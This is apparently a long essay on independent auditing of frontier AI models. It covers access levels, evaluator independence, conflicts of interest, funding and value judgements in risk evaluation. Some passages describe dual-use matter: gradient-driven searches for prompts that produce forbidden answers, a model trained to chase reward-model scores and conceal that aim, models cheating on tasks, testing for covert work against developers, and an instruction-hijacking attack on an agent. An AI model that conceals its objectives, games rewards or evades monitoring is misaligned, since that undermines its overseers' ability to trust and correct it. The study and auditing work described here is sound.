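Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the best-known case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They start by noting that a model has far too many possible inputs to sample adequately. The result of a black-box test therefore depends heavily on which prompts the evaluators try, and a different team might reach a different conclusion about the same model.

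White-box access lets evaluators search more efficiently for prompts that produce forbidden answers. They can calculate gradients, which show how much the model's output would change if they slightly changed each number in the input or the network. They can then keep altering a prompt in the direction that most increases the chance of a forbidden answer, until the model gives one or the search stops improving. They can also train the model a little further. If a few hundred examples restore detailed knowledge of weapons, earlier safety training had probably suppressed that knowledge without removing it.

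Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, data and the results of internal tests. For example, a model's outputs can show that it gives biased medical advice, but the auditor may need the training data to find out why and to judge whether a proposed fix is likely to work.

White-box access is useful to auditors even when a developer's customers have only black-box access. A black-box test is realistic for the public product on the day of release, but thousands of people may attack that product over many months, while an evaluator often has a small team and a few days. White-box methods partly compensate for this difference. They also cover cases where an attacker has more than a customer's access because someone stole the weights or the developer published them.

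White-box methods can overstate the danger a model poses. An evaluator who directly alters a network's internal activity may produce dangerous behaviour that no prompt could trigger. This shows that the ability exists in the model, but the evaluator still has to work out whether anyone could elicit it in practice.

### Three access levels for outside evaluators

The European Union's code of practice requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't specify what that means for each kind of test. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access.

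| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs and written reasoning, with filters on or off, and versions without safety training | Subjects covered in training, standing instructions, tools, details of the safeguards, short statements about internal results | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also token probabilities, filter responses and further training on the evaluator's own data | Also the methods behind internal tests and the product's detailed settings | At least 20 business days |
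| AL3 | Also full internal states, gradients and direct access to the filters | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 for even larger jumps or when the decision to release depends on the result. It interprets the code as requiring at least AL1 and considers AL2 clearly within developers' reach. When the paper was published in January 2026, no outside evaluator appeared to have tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model. This is based on public information, so developers may have granted more access than the paper reports.

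More access should reduce false negatives, in which evaluators miss a dangerous ability. A model might fail a biology test because it refuses to answer, while a version without safety training would show what it knows. Internal test results can also point evaluators to a weakness they hadn't thought of, and extra time lets them repair a broken tool and repeat the test.

A false positive occurs when evaluators overestimate a danger. They might conclude that an assistant could attack a company's network when the product has no tool for reaching one. Knowing how the developer will deploy the model would correct that mistake, and repeating a test would help show whether the model succeeded by luck. A false alarm could delay a safe product, so developers have their own reason to give evaluators enough access.

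The weakest form of information in the scheme is a yes-or-no statement. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. This is better than silence, because a company takes a legal and reputational risk by making a false statement. But METR couldn't use the assurance to check whether the internal tests were any good.

### A blind search for a hidden objective

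Much of the evidence for giving auditors deeper access comes from models with public weights, or from reasoning about which methods that access makes possible. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams who didn't know the objective to find it.

The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The documents claimed that reward models had biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these biases. It also began to exploit biases it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned to seek high scores in general, regardless of what the user wanted. Finally, they trained it to conceal that aim.

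Four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only send requests and read the answers, and it failed to find the objective. Successful methods included searching the training data, provoking revealing behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's activity into patterns that people can often label.

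The result favours deeper access, but it comes from only four teams. If access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the team with black-box access would still have had a one-in-four chance of being the one that failed. The exercise also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the data, because the three successful teams had both. Finally, the researchers had planted the objective with documents that described it fairly openly, and a harmful tendency that arises by accident might leave no such documents for auditors to find.

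In 2025 Anthropic had an AI agent audit the same model. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of its investigations. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised the rate to 42%. *AuditBench* (2026) extended the approach to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Tools for reading a model's internals sometimes helped, but the AI auditor did best with black-box tools that generated a wide variety of prompts.

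*AuditBench* gives reason to doubt that white-box methods always work best. Its results may reflect the auditor's skill as much as the access it had, because some tools that worked well on their own didn't help the agent, and skilled people might have used them better. Regulators can reasonably conclude that access to weights and training data can determine whether an audit succeeds, provided the auditors know how to use it, and that a large and varied set of ordinary tests is still worth running.

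### The four AI Assurance Levels

The three access levels describe what an evaluator receives. Brundage and colleagues designed their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence a whole audit can give. That confidence also depends on how long the audit lasts, how much of the company it covers and how much the auditors take on trust. For example, an audit that covers only the well-behaved assistant a developer sells could miss a riskier model that its own staff use internally.

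At AAL-1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time. They get some non-public information but rely heavily on the company for it. They could find serious faults in the assistant and rule out those that good tests would expose, but they might never learn about the internal model. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered this level the peak of current practice and recommended it as a baseline for frontier AI generally.

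At AAL-2, auditors see more, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. They might compare its list of internal models with its computing records, then interview the people who use the models. This should reveal a model that the company left off the list because it thought the model unimportant. A company could still fool the auditors by deliberately keeping a model out of its records. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon.

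At AAL-3, auditors would examine all relevant systems, processes and risks, and would make fewer assumptions. For example, they might want to measure chip use independently, so that a false record alone could not hide a model. At AAL-4, auditors would verify continuously and could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons. Brundage and colleagues want companies, governments and philanthropists to fund the research still needed, and the leading companies to try AAL-3 before AAL-4.

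Most pre-release testing in 2026 fits AAL-1 at best. METR's spring assessment of four companies went further, but relied on the companies for much of its information. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had deeper access, but only within the scope OpenAI set. The METR employees who have worked inside Anthropic since October probably come closest to the access AAL-2 requires. None of these arrangements could rule out deliberate deception.

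More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations want such access to become normal. Their open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls on companies to give outside evaluators the same systems, data, tools and rooms as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for customers' data. It also asks companies to let evaluators talk privately with relevant staff and communicate directly with the board. This would be a large improvement, but senior employees don't always know what is happening either, as the missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in showed.

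### Four business days with GPT-6 Astra

The same forum of outside evaluators publishes AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for their work. Evaluators who adopt it publish a checklist of the conditions they worked under, so readers can judge the result. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do in biology, helped develop the standard and describes its conditions as covering access and resources, conflicts of interest, control over methods and conclusions, open reporting, and the protection of sensitive information.

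AEF-1 requires enough technical access to assess the particular qualities being tested, so the right amount depends on the claim the auditor is checking. SecureBio asks for versions of the model as close as possible to the final product, and also for versions without filters or safety training. When it thinks its access was insufficient, it says so in its public report.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with the model. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, but then received only four business days (six calendar days), according to NPR. SecureBio notes in its disclosure that, under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Four is also below the minimum for the lowest of the three access levels.

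Auditors often get access for only a short period. SecureBio had access to two versions of GPT-5.5, with biological content filtering switched off, from 2 to 9 April 2026. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

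More computers can't fully make up for a short testing period. An evaluator can run thousands of questions in parallel over a weekend, but people still have to read the records, work out which failures came from faulty tools and repeat those tests. SecureBio's results for GPT-5.5 were clear on written questions, where the model beat every expert's score, but less conclusive on longer tasks that it had to carry out as an agent. Limited time may not have been the only reason, but a longer period would at least have allowed more attempts.

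Even 20 business days is too short to answer some questions. The randomised trial of novices in a biology laboratory lasted eight weeks, not counting recruitment or analysis. If a model is released a month after training ends, an evaluator can't repeat that trial before the release. The developer can either delay the release or rely on quicker tests and accept more uncertainty.

SecureBio's disclosure lets readers give the Astra assessment less weight than they would give a longer one. Without the disclosure, the public would probably have known only that an outside body had tested the model. But disclosure doesn't give evaluators more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this. Bak-Coleman adds in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that AEF-1 can't stop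 a company from using the prospect of future access to influence a current evaluation.

### Developers' objections to deeper access

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit what outsiders can see. Every outside account gives attackers another possible way in, and a model without safeguards would help a criminal with the same dangerous tasks that make it useful to evaluators. When Astra reached OpenAI's "critical" level for cybersecurity, OpenAI tightened the isolation around the model and encrypted its saved copies.

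Trade secrets are the second concern. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that access to token probabilities may let someone work out details of a model's design, including its size. Evaluators who work with several companies might also unintentionally carry useful knowledge from one to another. Deeper access also takes up staff time, because employees have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visits, often in the busy weeks before a release.

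The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, accepts that outside assessments can add expertise and build confidence in safety claims. It supports them "where appropriate", which leaves much to developers' judgement. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators are unlikely to leak information and that developers can probably reduce the risks with methods other industries already use.

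The simplest method is to let evaluators study the model without giving them a copy. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and evaluators send requests through a controlled connection, for example to read internal activity or to train a temporary version on their own data. This makes theft much harder. But evaluators can perform only the operations the connection allows, so a developer that leaves out an important one limits what the audit can find.

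A company can share documents in a reading room on its own premises, screen visitors and give them accounts that expire automatically. It can divide the work so that no single auditor sees everything. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share directly, though someone would have to check that the summary left out nothing important.

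Companies can also log which files each auditor opens. This deters leaks but reveals to the company what the auditors suspect. If an auditor spends a day on the records of one incident, managers may prepare the staff involved before auditors interview them. One remedy is for someone outside the company to hold the access logs and open them only when there is evidence of a leak.

A liaison officer and standard terms would reduce the burden on staff, because the two sides wouldn't have to negotiate every evaluation from scratch. Delay is harder to avoid, and during a 20-day test the developer may change the model so much that the findings no longer apply to the version it releases.

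### Keeping the auditor's tests secret

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If they test a model through the developer's ordinary connection, the questions reach the developer's servers in readable form and could end up in a later model's training data.

SecureBio keeps some tasks private and compares a model's scores on them with its scores on the rest. If a model solved 85% of the tasks that developers had seen and 60% of equally hard private ones, SecureBio would have reason to suspect that the model had learned the answers. SecureBio also puts unique strings of characters in its test files so it can search for leaked copies. It withholds the solutions and reports only overall scores, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model for particular tasks.

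A secure enclave offers stronger protection. It is a sealed part of a computer, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The developer and the evaluator first agree on the program to run inside it. In a step called attestation, the hardware produces a signed fingerprint of that program, and both sides check it. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions. The program runs the test and releases only the results that both sides agreed to share.

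MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an early trial of this kind of double-blind test. AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage directs, tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google couldn't see. Attestation by the hardware and agreed redactions of the code protected each side's secrets. The trial shows that the method can work with a leading company's model, but the evaluators still had to trust Google for part of the process. Enclaves are also awkward to use, and Charnock and colleagues note that all the parties have to be online at the same time.

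Cryptography could also show whether the version the evaluators tested was the one released. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for a version that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate". That version refused 66% of high-risk biology requests and correctly answered 99% of safe ones. SecureBio had several versions of Sol, and if OpenAI had released a different one, the 66% refusal rate might not have applied to it. A developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights before the test. Even a tiny change to the weights would change the fingerprint, so an auditor with access to the released model's weights could later check that it was the same model.

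A zero-knowledge proof would go further by letting a developer prove that the model with that fingerprint had earned a certain score on an agreed test, without revealing the weights. Such proofs need far more computation than the test itself and aren't yet practical for frontier models. They also prove only that the calculation was correct. An auditor would still have to judge whether the test was good and find out whether the company runs other, riskier models that it never submitted.

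## How can auditors be kept independent of the companies they judge?

An auditor is independent if its findings don't depend on what the company hopes they will be. Cryptography can keep an auditor's questions secret and show that a score was calculated honestly, but it can't stop a company from hiring the most lenient auditor it can find or cutting an awkward paragraph from the report. During 2026, developers decided which outsiders could study their unreleased models and on what terms, so readers have to work out how far those terms affected the findings.

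### How a company can influence an audit

Letting a company choose its auditor can bias the result even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five firms would each estimate how often a system oversteps its limits, and such estimates follow a bell curve with an average of 10% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A company that can predict which firm will give the lowest estimate can hire that firm and get an estimate of about 6.5% on average. Readers can't detect this bias from the report alone, because the firm did nothing wrong.

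An auditor paid by the company it judges has a reason to be lenient. According to Stan Ventures, a marketing company, OpenAI's 2025 terms offer assessors either money or subsidised computing and never tie payment to favourable results. Even so, an auditor who hopes for another contract still has an incentive to please the client. METR accepts no compensation for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though developers give it access and free use of their models.

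A company that sets the schedule also affects what the auditor can find. SecureBio had four days to test GPT-6 Astra. If a certain kind of fault turns up on average once in ten days of testing, an evaluator has a 33% chance of finding at least one in four days and an 86% chance in 20 days. Finding no faults in four days is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than finding none in 20.

Redaction distorts the evidence. Suppose four of an evaluator's ten findings are unfavourable and the company removes three of those four. Readers then see one unfavourable finding in seven instead of four in ten. If the evaluator may reveal that three findings are missing, readers can take into account that all three may be unfavourable. A company can also publish the results itself and choose which ones to include. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI wrote that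 it reports outside findings in its own system cards "where possible and relevant".

The threat of losing future access influences evaluators early, when they decide which questions to ask. METR lists 15 model evaluations since 2023, 12 of them done in partnership with developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. An evaluator that offended the main American developers would lose access to most of the models it studies. This may be one reason METR let companies leave its spring pilot silently.

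Evaluators can still resist these pressures. METR said publicly in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. One of its objections was that a survey with a small sample and coarse questions provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Anthropic later gave METR deeper access than it gave any other evaluator. This is one case, and METR doesn't depend on Anthropic's money, so a paid evaluator might have been less blunt.

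### A trial with polluting factories

The best experimental evidence on auditors' independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment in which the researchers and the regulator changed this for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned auditors to those plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians made "back-checks" by measuring a random sample of the same chimneys and pipes again. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

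Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors.

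The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest change compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had good reason to respond because the regulator could close a plant. The researchers changed several things together, so we can't tell from the trial how much each contributed.

Much of this design could work for AI. A regulator could keep a list of qualified evaluators, draw one at random for each standard test and pay the evaluator from a common fund. A second team could then repeat a random fifth of the tests. If an evaluator had falsified 10 of 100 results, a team that repeated 20 of the 100 tests would have about a 90% chance of catching at least one falsified result. The developer would have to preserve the exact model and settings for the second team.

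But evaluators have no agreed instrument for checking whether a model would conceal its aims, as a technician does for measuring soot again. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors who could do the same job. Only a few companies train frontier models, and biology specialists and teams that study the internals of neural networks can't do each other's work. I expect less outright falsification among AI evaluators and more omission, where a team doesn't look for problems that would embarrass its host. Repeating the reported tests won't reveal an omission, so the second team would also need time to search freely.

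### Who may publish what

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. According to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express based partly on unnamed sources, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October. Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in some of the talks by 8 October.

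Both companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators familiar to it chose their own methods, reached their own conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, but in June METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team for its post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

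One proposal for keeping secrets from rivals was to have company employees watch the embedded teams at work, but this would discourage staff from speaking openly. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But an evaluator with only one host can't compare companies and has more to lose if that host ends the arrangement.

Anthropic announced a system with three tiers of access on 15 October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

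| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (including SecureBio) | A narrow question, such as one chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, second tier | More of the company's information | Its findings without approval, though Anthropic may redact parts and the evaluator may object in public |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Risks, incidents and company practices | Much the same as the second tier |
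| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports, with limits on confidential evidence and staff interviews |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) | Its findings, under OpenAI's usual practice of redacting confidential information |
| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
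| OpenAI: Goodfire | Activity inside models during training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the strongest of these. METR's six embedded staff have company laptops and office space, but CNA reports that they can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing the redacted content. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who study the same risks.

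Anthropic's choice of Faculty as an evaluator raises a different problem, because Faculty belongs to Accenture, a consulting firm that sells Anthropic's products. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture planned to train 30,000 consultants to help customers adopt Claude, and that it had just made a similar deal with OpenAI. Anthropic and Accenture are also developing products together for heavily regulated industries. A damaging report from Faculty could reduce Accenture's sales. Faculty's staff may be honest, but readers can't see how the firm handles this conflict of interest, so a favourable report from Faculty should persuade them less than one from an evaluator with no stake in Anthropic's sales.

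Depending on the work, OpenAI offered its four assessors model versions, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo, which specialises in testing whether models deceive people, will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI request the removal of confidential evidence, but not the removal of a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

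Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from office rumours, but it could also keep the testimony an auditor most needs out of the published report. If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had ordered the team to ignore an alarm, and nobody had written the order down, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo could then tell readers that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

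Goodfire's role looks more like consulting than auditing. The company will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, and thezvi relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count as an independent judgement of them.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", but the November agreements don't provide it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessment team and choose which staff the team may interview. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that assessors can't read employees' Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers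 worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

The four studies are still worth doing. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines, and OpenAI and Transluce hope to follow their first six-week project with a broader one in early 2027. But thezvi notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

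Companies can also shape a report without deleting any findings. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the Hugging Face break-in, although the researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same. That is probably true, since the researchers had no evident reason to cover for OpenAI. But the change in emphasis still matters, because most people remember a report's emphasis better than its details.

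### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In early October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

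OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company called the matter a serious breach of trust. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. The company agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, which asked it to keep working with outside evaluators.

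Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. A company may have to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, and privacy rules can limit what it says afterwards. But the dismissals could damage later audits even if OpenAI was right. An employee who doesn't know what Korbak said wrong can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, so the easiest course is to say little.

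Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to break with METR, but so far it hasn't. On 22 October, according to METR's *Updates*, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. The November agreement followed, but all three former employees regard its terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

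METR proposed conditions on 14 October, a week after the researchers' letter. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, to let evaluators publish promptly, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would help only if managers couldn't find out who had attended. Prompt publication would stop a company from holding back a report until it had replaced the model it described. METR also wanted to study a developer's internal incidents and whether training might hide evidence of worse misbehaviour. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope it had agreed with METR was "less expansive" than this.

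### Accreditation and an overseer for auditors

Accreditation would require an official body to check evaluators' competence, security and conflicts of interest before they could perform recognised audits. Security matters because evaluators can be targets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Accreditation would exclude sham auditors, but a company could still pick the friendliest accredited one.

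An accrediting body would also need to know what a competent audit looks like. Cotra worries that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse", because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. For now, an accrediting body could judge how evaluators behave, including whether they follow the disclosure rules in AEF-1, more confidently than it could judge whether their conclusions are right.

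American accounting offers a model for supervising auditors after they are accredited. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts. In the previous year, Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for consulting and other work. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, inspects samples of their work and can punish them. It inspects the largest firms every year and gets most of its money from a levy on listed companies. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, but independent directors must do the hiring, and the law bars auditors from selling many other services to the same client. A similar rule for AI would probably disqualify Faculty from auditing Anthropic while Faculty's parent company, Accenture, sells Claude.

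Some evidence suggests that such inspections help. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign auditors whose governments allowed the board's inspections with those whose governments did not. Auditors who could be inspected warned more often that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. But the board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors often choose risky audits, so these figures overstate the general failure rate. Still, they show that professional auditors often fail to collect enough evidence, even with supervision and long-established standards.

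An overseer of AI auditors could read the full report before redaction and tell the public whether the missing passages would have changed the conclusion. No evaluator can provide this check alone. It would let the company keep its secrets without making readers choose between the company's word and the evaluator's.

### Who should pay, and could examiners live in?

If auditors were paid from a common fund, their income would no longer depend on satisfying the developer. Even a levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $5 million a year from a developer with $5 billion in revenue, enough for the several million that Brundage and colleagues expect the deepest audits to cost. The body that runs the fund, not the developer, would have to assign the work, as in Gujarat. It would also need a legal right of entry for its auditors, since even well-funded auditors can't do much if the company won't let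 them in.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Resident examiners learn how an institution works in practice and can notice problems between formal reviews. But bank examiners work for the government and have legal powers, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. METR's one advantage is that it can publish its findings, which bank examiners usually keep confidential.

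Examiners stationed inside a company can still miss problems. In 2012 the main federal regulator of national banks had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase when the bank lost some $6 billion on trades by its London office. A Senate investigation found that the regulator had missed several warning signs. Examiners who spend years at one company may also come to share its views, which is why regulators rotate the people in charge. METR has six people at Anthropic, and a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* thinks a team of that size will spend most of its time just keeping up with documents.

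The Hugging Face investigators had so much to read in six days that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. An auditor who has to use the audited company's models for such work becomes more dependent on the company, since a fault in those models could affect both the evidence and the auditor's interpretation of it.

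### The case for government evaluators

Philanthropy pays for much of the existing independent evaluation. METR, which says it is funded by donations, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October. These are large sums for small non-profits, but in a statement quoted in haggstrom's *The situation we are in*, METR calls independent organisations "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development. Donors can also have conflicts of interest. Coefficient Giving's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

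Governments can fund evaluators without relying on companies or donors, and can give them classified information about real attackers. Government evaluators have also produced useful results. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. It then combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent's instructions, and the full attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The attack could have let someone control the computer session the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

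CAISI and the UK's AISI have mostly tested models under voluntary agreements. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes what this meant for one release. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, but AISI couldn't properly test the final version, so the public had to take OpenAI's word for it. A government evaluator needs the power to delay a release until it has finished testing, and a deadline so that it can't delay indefinitely.

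Government evaluation is also expensive. AISI has advertised a budget of about £66 million a year, but public salaries rarely match those at AI companies. Governments also have their own reasons to want a particular answer. They buy AI systems, compete with other countries to host the companies, and may prefer to keep a new hacking technique secret for their own use. A minister can cut the budget of an institute whose findings are inconvenient. If a government body had the legal right of entry, and non-profits such as METR could work alongside it and publish separately, neither a developer nor a minister could easily suppress a finding alone.

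## How far should regulators defer to experts when the criteria are disputed?

An evaluator with full access and no stake in the result can still reach a conclusion that another honest expert rejects. The regulator then has to choose between them, usually without the skill to repeat either one's work. How far the regulator should defer depends on what the experts disagree about.

Suppose two experts on attacks against power grids disagree about how much risk a new model creates, with one estimating a 2% chance a year of a long blackout and the other 0.1%. A regulator has good reason to trust them over its own hunch because they have spent years on the subject. But if both settle on 0.1% and only one considers that tolerable, their knowledge of power grids gives neither of them special standing to decide for everyone else.

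Experts can still inform that decision, for example by comparing the risk with others that the public already accepts. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death as the most that an industrial site should normally impose on a member of the public, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Engineers can estimate where a plant falls between those thresholds, but HSE, a public body, chose them and published its reasoning for people to dispute. No public body has done the same for frontier AI. If "safe" is partly a contested concept in Gallie's sense, consulting more experts won't settle what the thresholds should be.

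### Value judgements inside the evidence

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make a value judgment whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. If this argument, which philosophers call the argument from inductive risk, is right, a regulator can't take only facts from experts and supply all the values itself.

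Suppose a model has probability p of being dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model is k times as bad as delaying a harmless one. Release then makes sense only if p × k is less than 1 − p, or p is below 1/(k + 1). Someone who sets k at 99 would release the model only if p is below 1%, while someone who sets k at 9 would release it at anything below 10%. If both accept an estimate of 5%, they will reach opposite decisions despite agreeing on the evidence. An expert who writes only that the model is "safe to release" has therefore chosen a value of k for the regulator, perhaps without realizing it.

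Rudner argued that experts can't avoid value judgments by reporting p and leaving k to others, because reporting a probability of 5% means accepting the claim that 5% is the right figure, and the evidence for that claim is incomplete too. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* strengthens the argument for scientists who advise governments, because they have to put their results into a form that policy makers can use. An evaluator whose real opinion is a vague range from 2% to 9% may have to tick a box marked "low" or "moderate". If a needless delay would do little harm and a missed danger would be terrible, ticking "moderate" is sensible, but the choice then depends on those consequences as well as the evidence.

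Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, found that scientists face the same kind of choice earlier in their work, when they select a method, classify their data and interpret the results. Her main case is research on whether dioxins cause cancer. Pathologists who examined the same rat liver slides disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting borderline slides as tumours makes false alarms about the chemical more likely and missed harm less likely.

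Evaluators of AI systems also face borderline cases. METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR counted cheating. METR published all three versions, so a reader who worries more about missed dangers than false alarms can use the highest. This seems like the right practice in general, because evaluators can't remove every value judgement from their work, but they can show where a different choice would have changed the result. A regulator can also tell evaluators beforehand which kind of error it considers worse.

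### Goldman's five tests

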